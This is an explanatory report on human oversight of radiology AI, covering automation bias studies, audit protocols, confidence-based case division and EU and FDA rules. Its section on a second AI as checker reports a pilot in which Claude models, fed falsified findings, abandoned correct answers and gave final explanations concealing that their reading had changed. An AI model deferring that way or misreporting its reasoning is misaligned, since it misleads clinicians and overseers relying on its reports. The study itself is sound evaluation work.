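Neither the videos nor the explanations made a significant difference to the radiologists' errors. Across all groups, they chose the right category 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. With only about 13 people per group, the researchers could have missed a modest benefit. More than half of the participants read fewer than ten mammograms a week, so radiologists who regularly read screening mammograms might respond differently.

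A general warning reminds radiologists that AI can be wrong, but it doesn't identify which of the 30 suggestions to doubt. When these radiologists disagreed with a suggestion, they were wrong 70% of the time, so a warning that made them disagree more often could have done harm.

Training can be more specific and cover a product's known errors. Readers who know that their software often misses a certain kind of tumour can search for it more carefully. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* recommends teaching the limits of AI early, because young pathologists are the most vulnerable to over-reliance. General instruction may not be enough, since a course on AI did not fully protect the physicians in the Pakistani trial.

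Training takes time, and it can make people too distrustful of the software. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* cites research finding that people's trust in an automated system drops quickly after it makes errors and is hard to restore. Readers who see only the failures may learn to ignore software that is usually right, so trainers should also tell them how common the failures are.

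### Reading before seeing the AI's answer

A radiologist who records her own judgment before seeing the AI's output has to search the whole image unaided. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared this arrangement with showing the output from the start. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output immediately. The other eight recorded provisional answers before seeing the output and could then revise them.

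The AI gave each finding a confidence score and marked those scoring 60% or more with a red triangle. Findings just above the cut-off are only slightly more likely to be present than those just below it, so the triangle causes most of any sudden jump in how often radiologists report them. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above it. Those who read the image before seeing the output reported 25% and 40%, so reading first roughly halved the triangle's effect.

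However, their accuracy hardly changed. On findings that experts usually agree about, radiologists who read first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) but less often when it was right (94% against 96%). Both differences could be due to chance. Because the AI was usually right, a small drop in accuracy on the cases it got right can cancel a larger gain on the cases it got wrong. Across all findings, radiologists who read first were 90% accurate, the others were 91% accurate, and the AI alone was 94% accurate.

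The radiologists who read the images before seeing the AI's answers revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and only about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's. Their first reading gave them some protection from the AI's mistakes, but it also anchored them to their own mistakes. Fogliato and colleagues cite research showing that people find it hard to reverse a decision.

People don't always keep their first answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer written dermatology questions, then showed them a language model's answer with its sources. When the physicians were wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 64% of the time. The difference from the veterinary radiologists may be partly because the physicians had one answer to reconsider for each question, while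 the radiologists had 33 for each image.

Reading first should also take longer, because the reader considers each case twice. Fogliato and colleagues found no delay, with both groups averaging just over three minutes per image. But the fastest participant averaged little more than a minute and the slowest over six, so a study of 19 people could easily miss a delay of half a minute. Even ten extra seconds per examination would add about 14 hours a year for a radiologist who reads 5,000. Reading first does, however, give the clinic a record of what the radiologist thought before and after seeing the AI's answer, which it can use in an audit and which may matter to jurors if a patient sues.

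### A box around the finding and a result on file

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested two other changes, which were drawing a box around a suspicious area and deleting the AI's result afterwards. The box gives the radiologist a definite place to check. Deleting the result may make it easier for her to disagree, because no record will show that she overruled software that turned out to be right.

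Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with lung cancer, in four sessions at least a month apart. For each X-ray, they decided whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They had no AI in the first session. They believed they were trying a different AI program in each of the other three, but the researchers had invented one set of results and used it in all three. Twelve of the results were wrong, with four cancers labelled normal and eight healthy patients labelled abnormal.

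In one AI session, the researchers said the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, and in another they said they would delete it. They varied the order of these two sessions. In the last session, the result stayed on file and a box marked the suspicious area on every X-ray labelled abnormal. One radiologist had suspected the experiment's purpose, so the researchers analysed only the other five.

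| Session | Missed cancers, among the four labelled normal | Unneeded CT scans, among the eight healthy patients labelled abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept on file, with a box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Radiologists did much worse on these 12 X-rays in all three AI sessions than without AI. The evidence that either remedy helped is much weaker. Five radiologists judging four cancers make only 20 decisions per session, so the drop in missed cancers from 33.0% to 20.7% with the box is a difference of two or three decisions. The drop in unneeded scans from 86.0% to 80.5% with deletion is a difference of about two decisions out of 40. Bernstein and colleagues report both differences as statistically significant, but results that depend on so few decisions need repeating. The six radiologists are also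 co-authors of the paper, although they learned of the deception only afterwards.

The box session always came last, when the radiologists had already seen every image three times. The four missed cancers also had no box, because boxes appeared only on X-rays labelled abnormal. If the boxes helped with those cancers, the effect was indirect. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved the radiologists mental effort, which they could use to search the unmarked ones. Practice could have had the same effect.

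A clinic that deletes the AI's results can't find out later how often its readers followed wrong ones, which is a serious drawback. It could instead store the results in an audit file outside the patient's record, but radiologists might worry about that file too.

### Why explanations can make a wrong answer convincing

Explanations can fail to help readers find errors, because a wrong answer can come with a plausible explanation. A heatmap may show that the software relied on a particular shadow without showing whether it interpreted the shadow correctly. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues also warn that busy readers may use only the parts of an explanation that support what they already think, and that a sophisticated display can make an answer look sound.

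Citations created a similar problem for the physicians in Chanda's study, who judged whether each source supported the model's answer. In cases where the physician had the right answer and the model had a wrong one, physicians who saw no support in the citations kept their own answer 23 times out of 25, while those who saw support kept it only 8 times out of 23.

Trusting an answer with good citations was usually sensible. The model was right on 93% of the questions where most of the physicians judged that a citation supported its answer, and on 66% of the others. Physicians' overall accuracy rose from 71% to 83% after they saw the model's answers. But the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. A physician who already found the wrong answer convincing may have read its sources more generously.

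Explanations also helped in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, an experiment in which radiologists checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% without. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the gain seems to have come from fewer false alarms. Explanations of this kind may therefore reduce commission errors more than omission errors, because a false mark is easier to check than a missing one.

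The type of explanation also matters. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, researchers interviewed users of an AI that works out how far a cancer has spread. One type of explanation let users verify individual tumour sites but not the logic that led from those sites to a stage. Users most trusted a type that resembled clinical reasoning, but it took more mental effort. A systematic review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, found that explanations were associated with greater trust in four of seven imaging studies, but greater trust is an improvement only if it rises mainly when the AI is right.

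### Showing uncertainty or hiding the answer

Readers could also better decide when to rely on the AI if they knew how uncertain its output was. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports that when wrong AI guidance led examiners to change a correct decision, the AI's output was often unstable. A display of uncertainty might have warned the examiners, but the study did not test one.

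Researchers presented such a display for mammography at RSNA's annual meeting in late 2026. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes its three zones, which are for reliable positive results, reliable negative results and uncertain results. For uncertain results, the display suggests that radiologists rely on their own assessment. Sensitivity was 95% with the display, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% for unassisted readers, though the article's summary gives 93% for the display.

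The researchers seem to have tested the display on readers, not just run the software on stored images. Hall compares the results with unassisted reading, and researcher Manisha Bahl told him that "larger reader studies" are needed. But the article doesn't say how many readers or mammograms the test involved. The test set must have contained a much higher share of cancers than a screening clinic sees, because about a third of the women whom unassisted readers cleared had cancer. The display made no significant difference to specificity or to readers' overall ability to distinguish cancers from normal images. Without more data, we can't tell whether it improved their judgment or mainly made them more willing to recall women.

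An uncertainty display helps only if the software tends to report high uncertainty when it is wrong. If the software misses a cancer and puts the image in the "reliable negative" zone, the radiologist has even more reason to pass it.

A stricter design hides the AI's answer whenever its confidence is low, so that a doubtful answer can't influence the reader. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes how Dutch researchers applied a related rule to more than 40,000 past examinations. They used the AI's decision only when its confidence was high and relied on radiologists' readings for the rest. According to AJMC's *AI assisted mammography practical applications*, the AI was more accurate on the examinations it rated as certain. But the radiologists had made their readings earlier, so the study can't show how people behave when the AI's answer is missing.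 Radiologists would lose its help on hard cases, and they might take a blank display as a sign that something is wrong.

### Audits and planted errors

An arrangement that works in an experiment can still fail in a particular clinic, so managers need to know how their own clinicians behave. Ong, Merle and colleagues, in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, suggest monitoring how often clinicians agree with the AI. This is easy if the clinic's computers already record both answers, but the result is hard to interpret. A radiologist who overrules the software in 2% of cases may be following it blindly, or the software may be wrong in only 2% of cases. A change over time is more informative. If a radiologist starts to overrule the same software half as often, her manager should find out why.

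A clinic can audit individual disagreements to see whether readers overrule the AI at the right times. If it records each reader's answers before and after seeing the AI's, it can measure how often readers corrected their mistakes when the AI was right and how often they kept their correct answers when the AI was wrong. Both rates were about 64% in Chanda's study. In screening, the clinic would have to wait for follow-up to learn who was right, even when the reader and the AI agreed, since both may have missed a cancer.

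A clinic can get an answer faster by planting errors. It adds old examinations with known outcomes to the worklist, including cancers that its software missed. Readers know that some cases are tests but not which ones, and the clinic keeps the results out of patients' files. It can measure the AI's influence by hiding the software's output on half of the planted cases. If it planted 50 cancers that the software missed, and its readers behaved like those in Taib's study, they would find about 18 of the 25 shown without AI output and about 10 of the 25 shown with it. The laboratory experiments on automation bias used much the same method, so it can measure the bias, but they don't show that regular testing reduces it.

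Planted cases can also change how people read. Fifty planted cancers would raise the number a radiologist sees in 5,000 examinations from about 30 to 80. If she responds by lowering her threshold for recall, as Al-Bazzaz and colleagues would expect, she might recall more healthy women, and her results on the planted cases might overstate how alert she would be on an ordinary list.

### What medicine could borrow from aviation

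Ong and colleagues, who include flight safety specialists from Lufthansa, make five proposals based on aviation's experience with automation. These include having hospitals regularly measure clinicians' performance and require some practice without AI, much as airlines encourage pilots to fly manually when conditions are easy. Trainees would develop basic skills before using AI, and clinicians would learn how AI works and where it fails.

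They would then practise in simulations in which the AI goes wrong, and discuss their decisions afterwards. Airline pilots already train this way, and European rules require 48 hours in a simulator every three years. Hospitals could also turn off the AI without notice for "surprise breaks", to see whether staff can work safely without it.

The last proposal is that clinicians should understand their software well enough to know when to stop using it. Pilots who no longer understand what the automation is doing must reduce it step by step, or switch it off, until they understand it again.

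The comparison with aviation is weakest on feedback. Instruments show a pilot the aircraft's speed during the flight, and a pilot who takes manual control soon sees the effect. A radiologist who switches off the AI has only the same image, and she may not learn for two years that she missed a cancer. She also can't test a decision in advance, as JPL's engineers can with their digital twin.

Ong and colleagues acknowledge other differences. Patients vary more than aircraft do, and oversight in healthcare may be more fragmented and less well funded. Automatic landing systems have certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind, but it is unclear whether engineers can set similar limits for generative AI. Even in aviation, the reforms did not end the problem. In 2013 the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 relied on an automatic throttle that they had set up wrongly, and the aircraft slowed too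 much and crashed at San Francisco.

The case for unaided practice also depends on whether clinicians lose skill from using AI. Ong and colleagues cite the Polish colonoscopy study, but the two later studies found no similar decline. Patients whose images a radiologist reads without AI also lose any benefit from it. A second reader could make up for some of that loss, and the clinic could use the same cases to measure how its readers perform without AI.

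### A protocol for one mammography session

Suppose a radiologist has 100 screening examinations to read, one of them planted, and would normally be the only person reading them. No trial appears to have tested the following combination of remedies.

1. Before starting, she spends five minutes on three old examinations that the software got wrong, at least one of them a cancer it missed. She also sees how often it makes such errors.
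2. She reads each new examination without AI, marks any area that worries her and records whether she would recall the woman.
3. The software then shows its score and marks, or the word "uncertain" instead. On five examinations chosen at random, it shows nothing, and a second radiologist also reads those.
4. She records her final decision. If she marked an area but now wants to pass the examination, a second radiologist reads it without seeing the AI's output.
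5. If she passes an examination that the software ranks among the riskiest 1%, she discusses it with a colleague.
6. At the end, she learns whether she caught the planted case. The clinic removes that case from the worklist and stores her first and final answers with the AI's output for later audits.

Suppose the radiologist marks a faint shadow on an examination and the software then gives it a low score. With an ordinary concurrent aid, she might drop her suspicion without anyone else knowing. Under this protocol, a colleague reads the examination before anyone can clear the patient.

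Considering the AI's output after her own reading might add ten seconds per examination, or about 17 minutes per session. If she dropped three suspicions, her colleague would read eight examinations, including the five chosen at random, and would discuss perhaps one more. With full double reading, the colleague would read all 100.

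## When can the human check be reduced or removed?

Even under that protocol, a radiologist reads all 100 examinations. If the software is good enough, a clinic may ask whether she needs to read all of them, or any. Letting the software decide alone would save her time, and under some conditions it would also find more cancers.

### How adding a reader can lower detection

Suppose 100 women have cancer and an AI working alone finds 90 of them. A radiologist who reviews its output accepts 95% of its correct findings, or 85.5 cancers, and wrongly dismisses the other 4.5. If she also finds 8 of the 10 cancers that the AI missed, the pair finds 93.5. But if she relies on the AI and finds only 3 of the 10, the pair finds 88.5, fewer than the AI alone.

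In general, if the AI finds a share *a* of the cancers, and the reader accepts a share *k* of those and finds a share *r* of the rest, the pair finds

*ak* + (1 − *a*)*r*

The reader raises detection only if she adds more cancers, (1 − *a*)*r*, than she dismisses, *a*(1 − *k*). In the illustration, she has to find more than 45% of the AI's misses. Taib's readers were well above that threshold without their software (71%) and below it with the software (39%), so whether a reader raises detection could depend on deference alone.

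The radiologist's task gets harder as the AI improves. In El Espectador, a Colombian newspaper, the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz imagines an AI that finds 95% of lung nodules when radiologists find 90%. He argues against replacing the radiologists, because they would catch some of the 5% the AI missed. They probably would, but if they also rejected 5% of its correct findings, they would have to catch 95% of its misses to find as many nodules as the AI would alone. If they rejected only 1%, catching 19% would be enough.

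A reader who lowers detection may still be worth having because she removes false alarms. Suppose the AI also flags 500 healthy women and she clears 400 of them. If the pair finds 88.5 cancers and the AI alone finds 90, having her check the results loses 1.5 cancers and spares 400 women further tests. But the programme could also reduce false alarms by raising the AI's threshold. A fair test would therefore set the threshold so that the AI alone raises as many false alarms as the pair, then compare how many cancers each finds.

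### People, AI and both together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23, plausible range −0.39 to −0.07).

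When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. This may be because people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong.

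The experiments varied widely, and the participants included students and online workers as well as doctors. Using the better of two measured scores as the baseline also favours the baseline slightly, because luck may have raised the higher score. The average therefore predicts the result at any particular clinic poorly, but it gives managers a good reason to measure the AI alone as well as the assisted reader.

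In an experiment first reported in 2023, 227 radiologists judged chest X-rays with or without an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, and with or without the patient's clinical history (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*). The researchers compared the answers with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. The AI's estimates were closer to that pooled opinion than those of 78% of the participants.

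When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, they moved their own towards them but were no more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident that the patient did not have the disease, and fell when the AI was uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI never saw, brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the standard, a small gain that shows people can have useful information the software lacks.

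Agarwal and colleagues explain the missing benefit with a model of how radiologists combine the two opinions:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + *d* × log(own odds)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the AI's output is in patients with the disease than in patients without it. The best-fitting weights were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its output as independent of their own judgment, although both were based largely on the same X-ray.

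Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of disease, and the AI's output is four times as common in patients with the disease as in patients without it. If the output reflects something she hasn't considered, the chance should rise to 50%. If it reflects a shadow she already took into account, the chance should stay at 20%. The model predicts about 30% in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second.

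### Dividing the cases

If radiologists combine the AI's opinion with their own badly, a clinic could give each case to either the AI or a radiologist. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to calculate which arrangement would work best for each X-ray. One finding they studied was airspace opacity, a sign that something other than air is filling part of the lung. The best policy for it let the AI decide when it was confident that the sign was absent, and sent most uncertain cases to a radiologist who could not see the AI's output. Even when a missed diagnosis was assumed to be extremely costly, the policy used radiologists for about half of the cases. It led to fewer costly errors than radiologists working alone and saved about half the cost of their time.

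That is a calculation, and no clinic has tested the policy on new patients. The calculation covers one disease at a time, whereas a radiologist looks for everything on the same image. The AI also dates from 2019. A better one could handle more cases, and radiologists with more practice might learn to combine its output with their own judgment.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reported a similar result from a later experiment on fact-checking. The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the rest. It also showed people the AI's prediction, but showing it added almost nothing. People put in less effort when they saw a confident prediction, which is another reason not to ask them to review cases that the AI will nearly always get right.

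The cardiologist Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar propose such a "division of labor" for radiology. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'* describes three versions. The AI can go first, for example by gathering the patient's history before the radiologist reads the image. The radiologist can go first and leave the AI to draft the report. Or the clinic can assign whole cases, some to the AI, some to radiologists and some to both. The proposal is not independent support for the chest X-ray study, because Rajpurkar helped write that study. He also has a commercial interest in the proposal, because he co-founded a radiology AI company.

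Only the last version removes a person from the reading. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 chest X-rays, and the AI rates 500 of them as confidently normal, two of which show disease. The clinic could work as follows:

- The AI reports the 500 confident normals, and no radiologist opens them unless the clinic selects them for an audit.
- A radiologist reads the uncertain images without seeing the AI's output.
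- A radiologist also reads the images that the AI rates as probably abnormal, because a positive result leads to treatment or more tests.
- Any image of a kind the AI handles badly goes to a radiologist, whatever its score.

If the radiologist has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%, she would find one or two more cases of disease by reading the 500 and raise about 50 false alarms. Reading them would take 23 hours at the 2.8 minutes per patient that radiologists took in the chest X-ray experiment. Whether to spend those hours depends on what the missed disease is and what else she could do with the time.

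An audit of this group needs many images. A random sample of 25 of the 500 would contain a missed case only about one time in ten, so the clinic would have to pool results over months. It could watch for sudden faults by tracking the share of images the AI clears. If that share jumps from 50% to 60% in a week, the mix of patients or the software's behaviour has probably changed.

### AI that acts without a reader

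Agarwal and colleagues note that the tools the FDA has approved usually support clinicians rather than operate alone. One exception is IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in April 2018 to screen for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph both eyes, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months. No doctor has to interpret the photographs.

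The authorisation covered adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It excluded pregnant patients and people with warning signs such as persistent vision loss. The FDA reported that in a trial of 900 patients at ten clinics, the software correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild retinopathy and 89.5% of those without it. If 100 of 1,000 patients had more than mild retinopathy, the software would miss about 13 of them and refer about 95 others unnecessarily.

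A radiology department might reject a reader with those error rates, but they are easier to accept in diabetic eye screening because many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye examination and would often otherwise have no check. The software also has only one task, a specialist examines everyone it refers, and most patients whose disease it misses should have another chance of detection a year later.

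Software can also report normal chest X-rays on its own. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which issues a report only when it rates an image as normal with high confidence and sends all other images to a radiologist. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested ChestLink on stored images from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals, 1,100 of whom had an abnormal X-ray.

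The software recognised 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images, a sensitivity of 99.1%, and missed only one of the 617 with a critical abnormality. The developers achieved this by making it very cautious, so it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal images. It would have reported 130 X-rays without a radiologist, including the ten abnormal ones it missed. Those 130 are under 9% of the total, so it would save little work in a hospital with so many sick patients. A clinic with healthier patients could automate a larger share.

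### Unfamiliar scanners and rare diseases

The argument for removing the human reader depends on error rates measured on particular patients and machines. A new scanner may produce sharper or noisier images, and the software may then give high-confidence scores to images unlike those it was tested on. Nina Kottler, a radiologist who leads clinical AI at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, tells El Espectador that doctors need to know such weak points, and gives the example of a tool that is wrong on 30% of scans in which the patient has moved. A clinic that knows this can send those scans to a person, but it can't do the same for weaknesses nobody has found yet.

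*OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on confidence in medical AI, cites research finding that methods designed to guarantee a limit on errors become less reliable when the patients or images change. It also cites evidence that a model's confidence can be accurate on average but badly wrong for conditions rare in its training data.

For the same reason, it is hard to test an AI on rare diseases. If a disease appears in one image in 10,000, a test on 5,000 images will probably contain no examples. Even 100,000 images would contain only about ten, too few to distinguish a sensitivity of 90% from one of 60%. A radiologist may never have seen the disease either, but she can recognise that an image looks strange and ask a colleague or check the patient's history.

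Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don’t?* that this kind of late intervention is often too slow and inconsistent to be a reliable safeguard, and that people should put their effort into designing the system before anyone uses it. His examples come from policing and emergency response. Radiologists have more time than emergency dispatchers, but his advice still suits scans that the AI confidently classifies as normal, where a person adds little to each case and the choice of threshold matters a great deal. It is less convincing for faults that the designers could not foresee.

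### Confident errors

Dividing cases by confidence has the same weakness as an uncertainty display, because the AI may be confident when it is wrong. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports on RadLE 2.0, a 2026 test of how well confidence matches accuracy, from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. Radiologists and 16 AI models diagnosed 200 cases and rated their confidence from 0 to 4. A high-confidence answer earned full points if it was correct and lost the same number if it was wrong, while "I don't know" scored zero.

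The radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the highest-scoring model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The strongest models made nearly as many correct diagnoses as the radiologists, so much of the gap came from confident mistakes. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at handing cases to a person. Models built for medicine tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong.

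A model can score higher by saying "I don't know" on some cases, even if it would have gotten some of them right. A fully confident answer earns the maximum of ten points if right and loses ten if wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. A model that answers 100 cases with full confidence and gets 60 right scores 600 − 400 = 200. If it instead says "I don't know" on 30 of the cases it would get wrong and 10 it would get right, it scores 500 − 100 = 400.

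Under this rule, a fully confident answer is worth giving whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. A hospital would need a much stricter rule. If a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the AI should answer only when its answer is at least 99% likely to be right.

Models have improved quickly on diagnosis. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and Kaza (2025) found that radiologists got 83% of the 50 difficult cases in the test's first version right, while the best model got 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) reported that Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51%, compared with 45% for trainees. The lab plans to keep adding models to version 2.0, but scores for models released since the original 16 do not appear to be public yet.

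RadLE tests general-purpose models on unusually hard cases, so it is weak evidence about a narrow product that only clears normal X-rays. People are also overconfident on hard cases. In an Israeli study, professionals diagnosed only about 37% of difficult X-rays correctly but were very confident, according to Ynet's *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (2026, in Hebrew).

Developers can train models to state confidence that better matches their accuracy. In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), an ordinary model's statements were hardly more accurate at the highest confidence (45%) than at a confidence of 6 or more out of 10 (43%). Training raised these figures to 64% and 47%, which made the confidence ratings informative. However, only 53 statements received the highest rating, and about a third of those were still wrong. *Just how sure are you?* (2026)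 reports that a similar method reduced wrong recommendations on multiple-choice questions about medical images because the model declined to answer when it was unsure.

Even when a model is right to decline a case, its refusal can lead the person who takes over to make mistakes. *OmniMed-Jev* cites a 2025 study in which clinicians who knew that a model had declined to answer missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians with no model. They may have taken the refusal to mean that there was nothing to find. Under the division of cases described above, the radiologist would not see the refusal, although she might guess that she receives the difficult cases.

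### A second AI as the checker

A clinic that is short of radiologists might ask another AI to check the reading. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) tested how such a checker responds to a false finding in a small pilot, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*. They gave four of Anthropic's Claude models 20 medical images, each with a yes-or-no question. After a model answered from the image alone, they told it the opposite of the truth and asked again. The false finding came either from an image-analysis tool that the model could call or from a sentence attributed to a radiologist.

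The table covers only cases in which the model's original answer was right.

| Model | Gave up its correct answer after the tool's false finding | Gave it up after the radiologist's supposed finding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (18 cases) | 83% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (14 cases) | 43% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (15 cases) | 20% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5 (13 cases) | 8% | 77% |

Opus 5 abandoned a correct answer in ten of 13 cases when the false finding supposedly came from a radiologist, but in only one when it came from the tool. In 16 of 18 cases it gave the same answer whether the tool was right or wrong, so it seems to have mostly ignored the tool rather than judged its findings well. Some of Sonnet 5's apparent resistance arose because it never called the tool in seven of its 15 cases, and so never saw the false finding.

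The models' final explanations did not show that their readings had changed. In one case, Opus 5 first described the diaphragm on an X-ray as having its normal dome shape. After reading the radiologist's supposed finding, it reported that the dome shape was lost. A person who read only the final explanation would have thought that the model and the radiologist had independently seen the same thing.

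Roy and colleagues planned to test 251 cases but tested only 20, so the percentages are very rough. The pilot also can't show that the word "radiologist" made the difference. The model received the tool's finding as structured data after requesting it, while the finding attributed to a radiologist arrived as ordinary text that the model could not avoid. The model may also have been agreeing with the user. Telling the models to verify the tool's findings against the image seemed to help the weaker models, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

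An AI that checks a radiologist's readings adds nothing if it defers on the cases the radiologist got wrong, however accurate it is alone. This is true even though it can be sensible to defer to a radiologist who is usually right. A clinic that wants a second opinion from an AI should get the AI's answer before showing it anyone else's, use ordinary code to compare that answer with the radiologist's, and send disagreements to a person. The clinic should also test the AI beforehand on images that its radiologists had misread.

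## What do regulators require, and who is liable?

Regulation and liability limit how much checking a clinic can give up. Regulators set conditions that AI software must meet before a company can sell it. If a patient is harmed, a court may have to decide whether the person who used the software was careful enough.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system, which must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital. These measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, and take into account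 misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee.

As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

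In breast screening, a radiologist can meet the first condition only if someone tells her which tumours the software tends to miss. She can override a low score if the clinic lets her recall any woman on her list. Stopping the software is harder where a hospital uses it for triage, because the hospital needs enough radiologists to return to double reading.

Article 14 names automation bias as a particular concern in systems that give people information or recommendations, as most imaging aids do. But the clause requires only that overseers can stay aware of the bias, so a provider might satisfy it by putting a warning in the manual. That might change little, since in the experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, a video about AI's pitfalls made no significant difference to radiologists' errors. The general requirement that people can oversee the system "effectively" is potentially stricter,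 because a regulator could ask for evidence that readers catch the software's mistakes.

The article does not require a person to check every output. Software that reports normal X-rays on its own could probably comply if staff monitored its results and could stop it.

A separate article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports governance specialists' warning that oversight can't be relied on to manage every risk, because it depends on what those people know and are allowed to do.

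The act requires checks by at least two people for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that matches a face on camera to a list of names. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate. The exception therefore covers some of the uses where a false match could do most harm. According to a recital (an explanatory note in the act) reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two people may work for different organisations, and one may be the system's operator.

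The article doesn't require the second person to work without knowing the first person's answer, or to use different evidence, although the word "separately" suggests two judgments. Two officers who compare the same blurred photograph with the same lookalike may well make the same mistake.

### When the EU duties begin

The first high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives two new dates. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment and education, so the two-person rule starts then. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law, which the law firm CMS says include medical devices.

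A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that the vast majority of AI medical devices meet this test, including diagnostic imaging software. Some low-risk devices that makers can certify themselves may fall outside the category.

The requirements could still change before August 2028. During negotiations on the amendment, the European Parliament proposed handling medical AI mainly through device law, as manufacturers wanted, but the final compromise left devices under both device law and the AI Act. The European Commission can now limit requirements that duplicate device law. In December 2025 it also proposed revising device law so that the AI Act would apply to medical devices only to a limited extent.

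### The FDA and the reader's role

The FDA authorises each product for a particular use, which influences the role of the person reading the images. Under a 2016 US law, some software that supports doctors' decisions is not a medical device. To be exempt, the software must let the doctor independently review the basis for its recommendations, and it must not analyse medical images. Software that scores mammograms is therefore a device, even if a radiologist carefully checks its scores.

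The company has to state an intended use and support it with evidence and labelling. A concurrent aid, for example, comes with instructions that the radiologist should also interpret the image. Triage software may move a scan up the queue, but the radiologist still makes the diagnosis. These limits apply more to the company than to the doctor, because the FDA generally doesn't regulate how doctors use a device they can legally buy. If a radiologist looks only at the areas the software marks, the FDA is unlikely to intervene, but a patient's lawyer could use the instructions against the radiologist.

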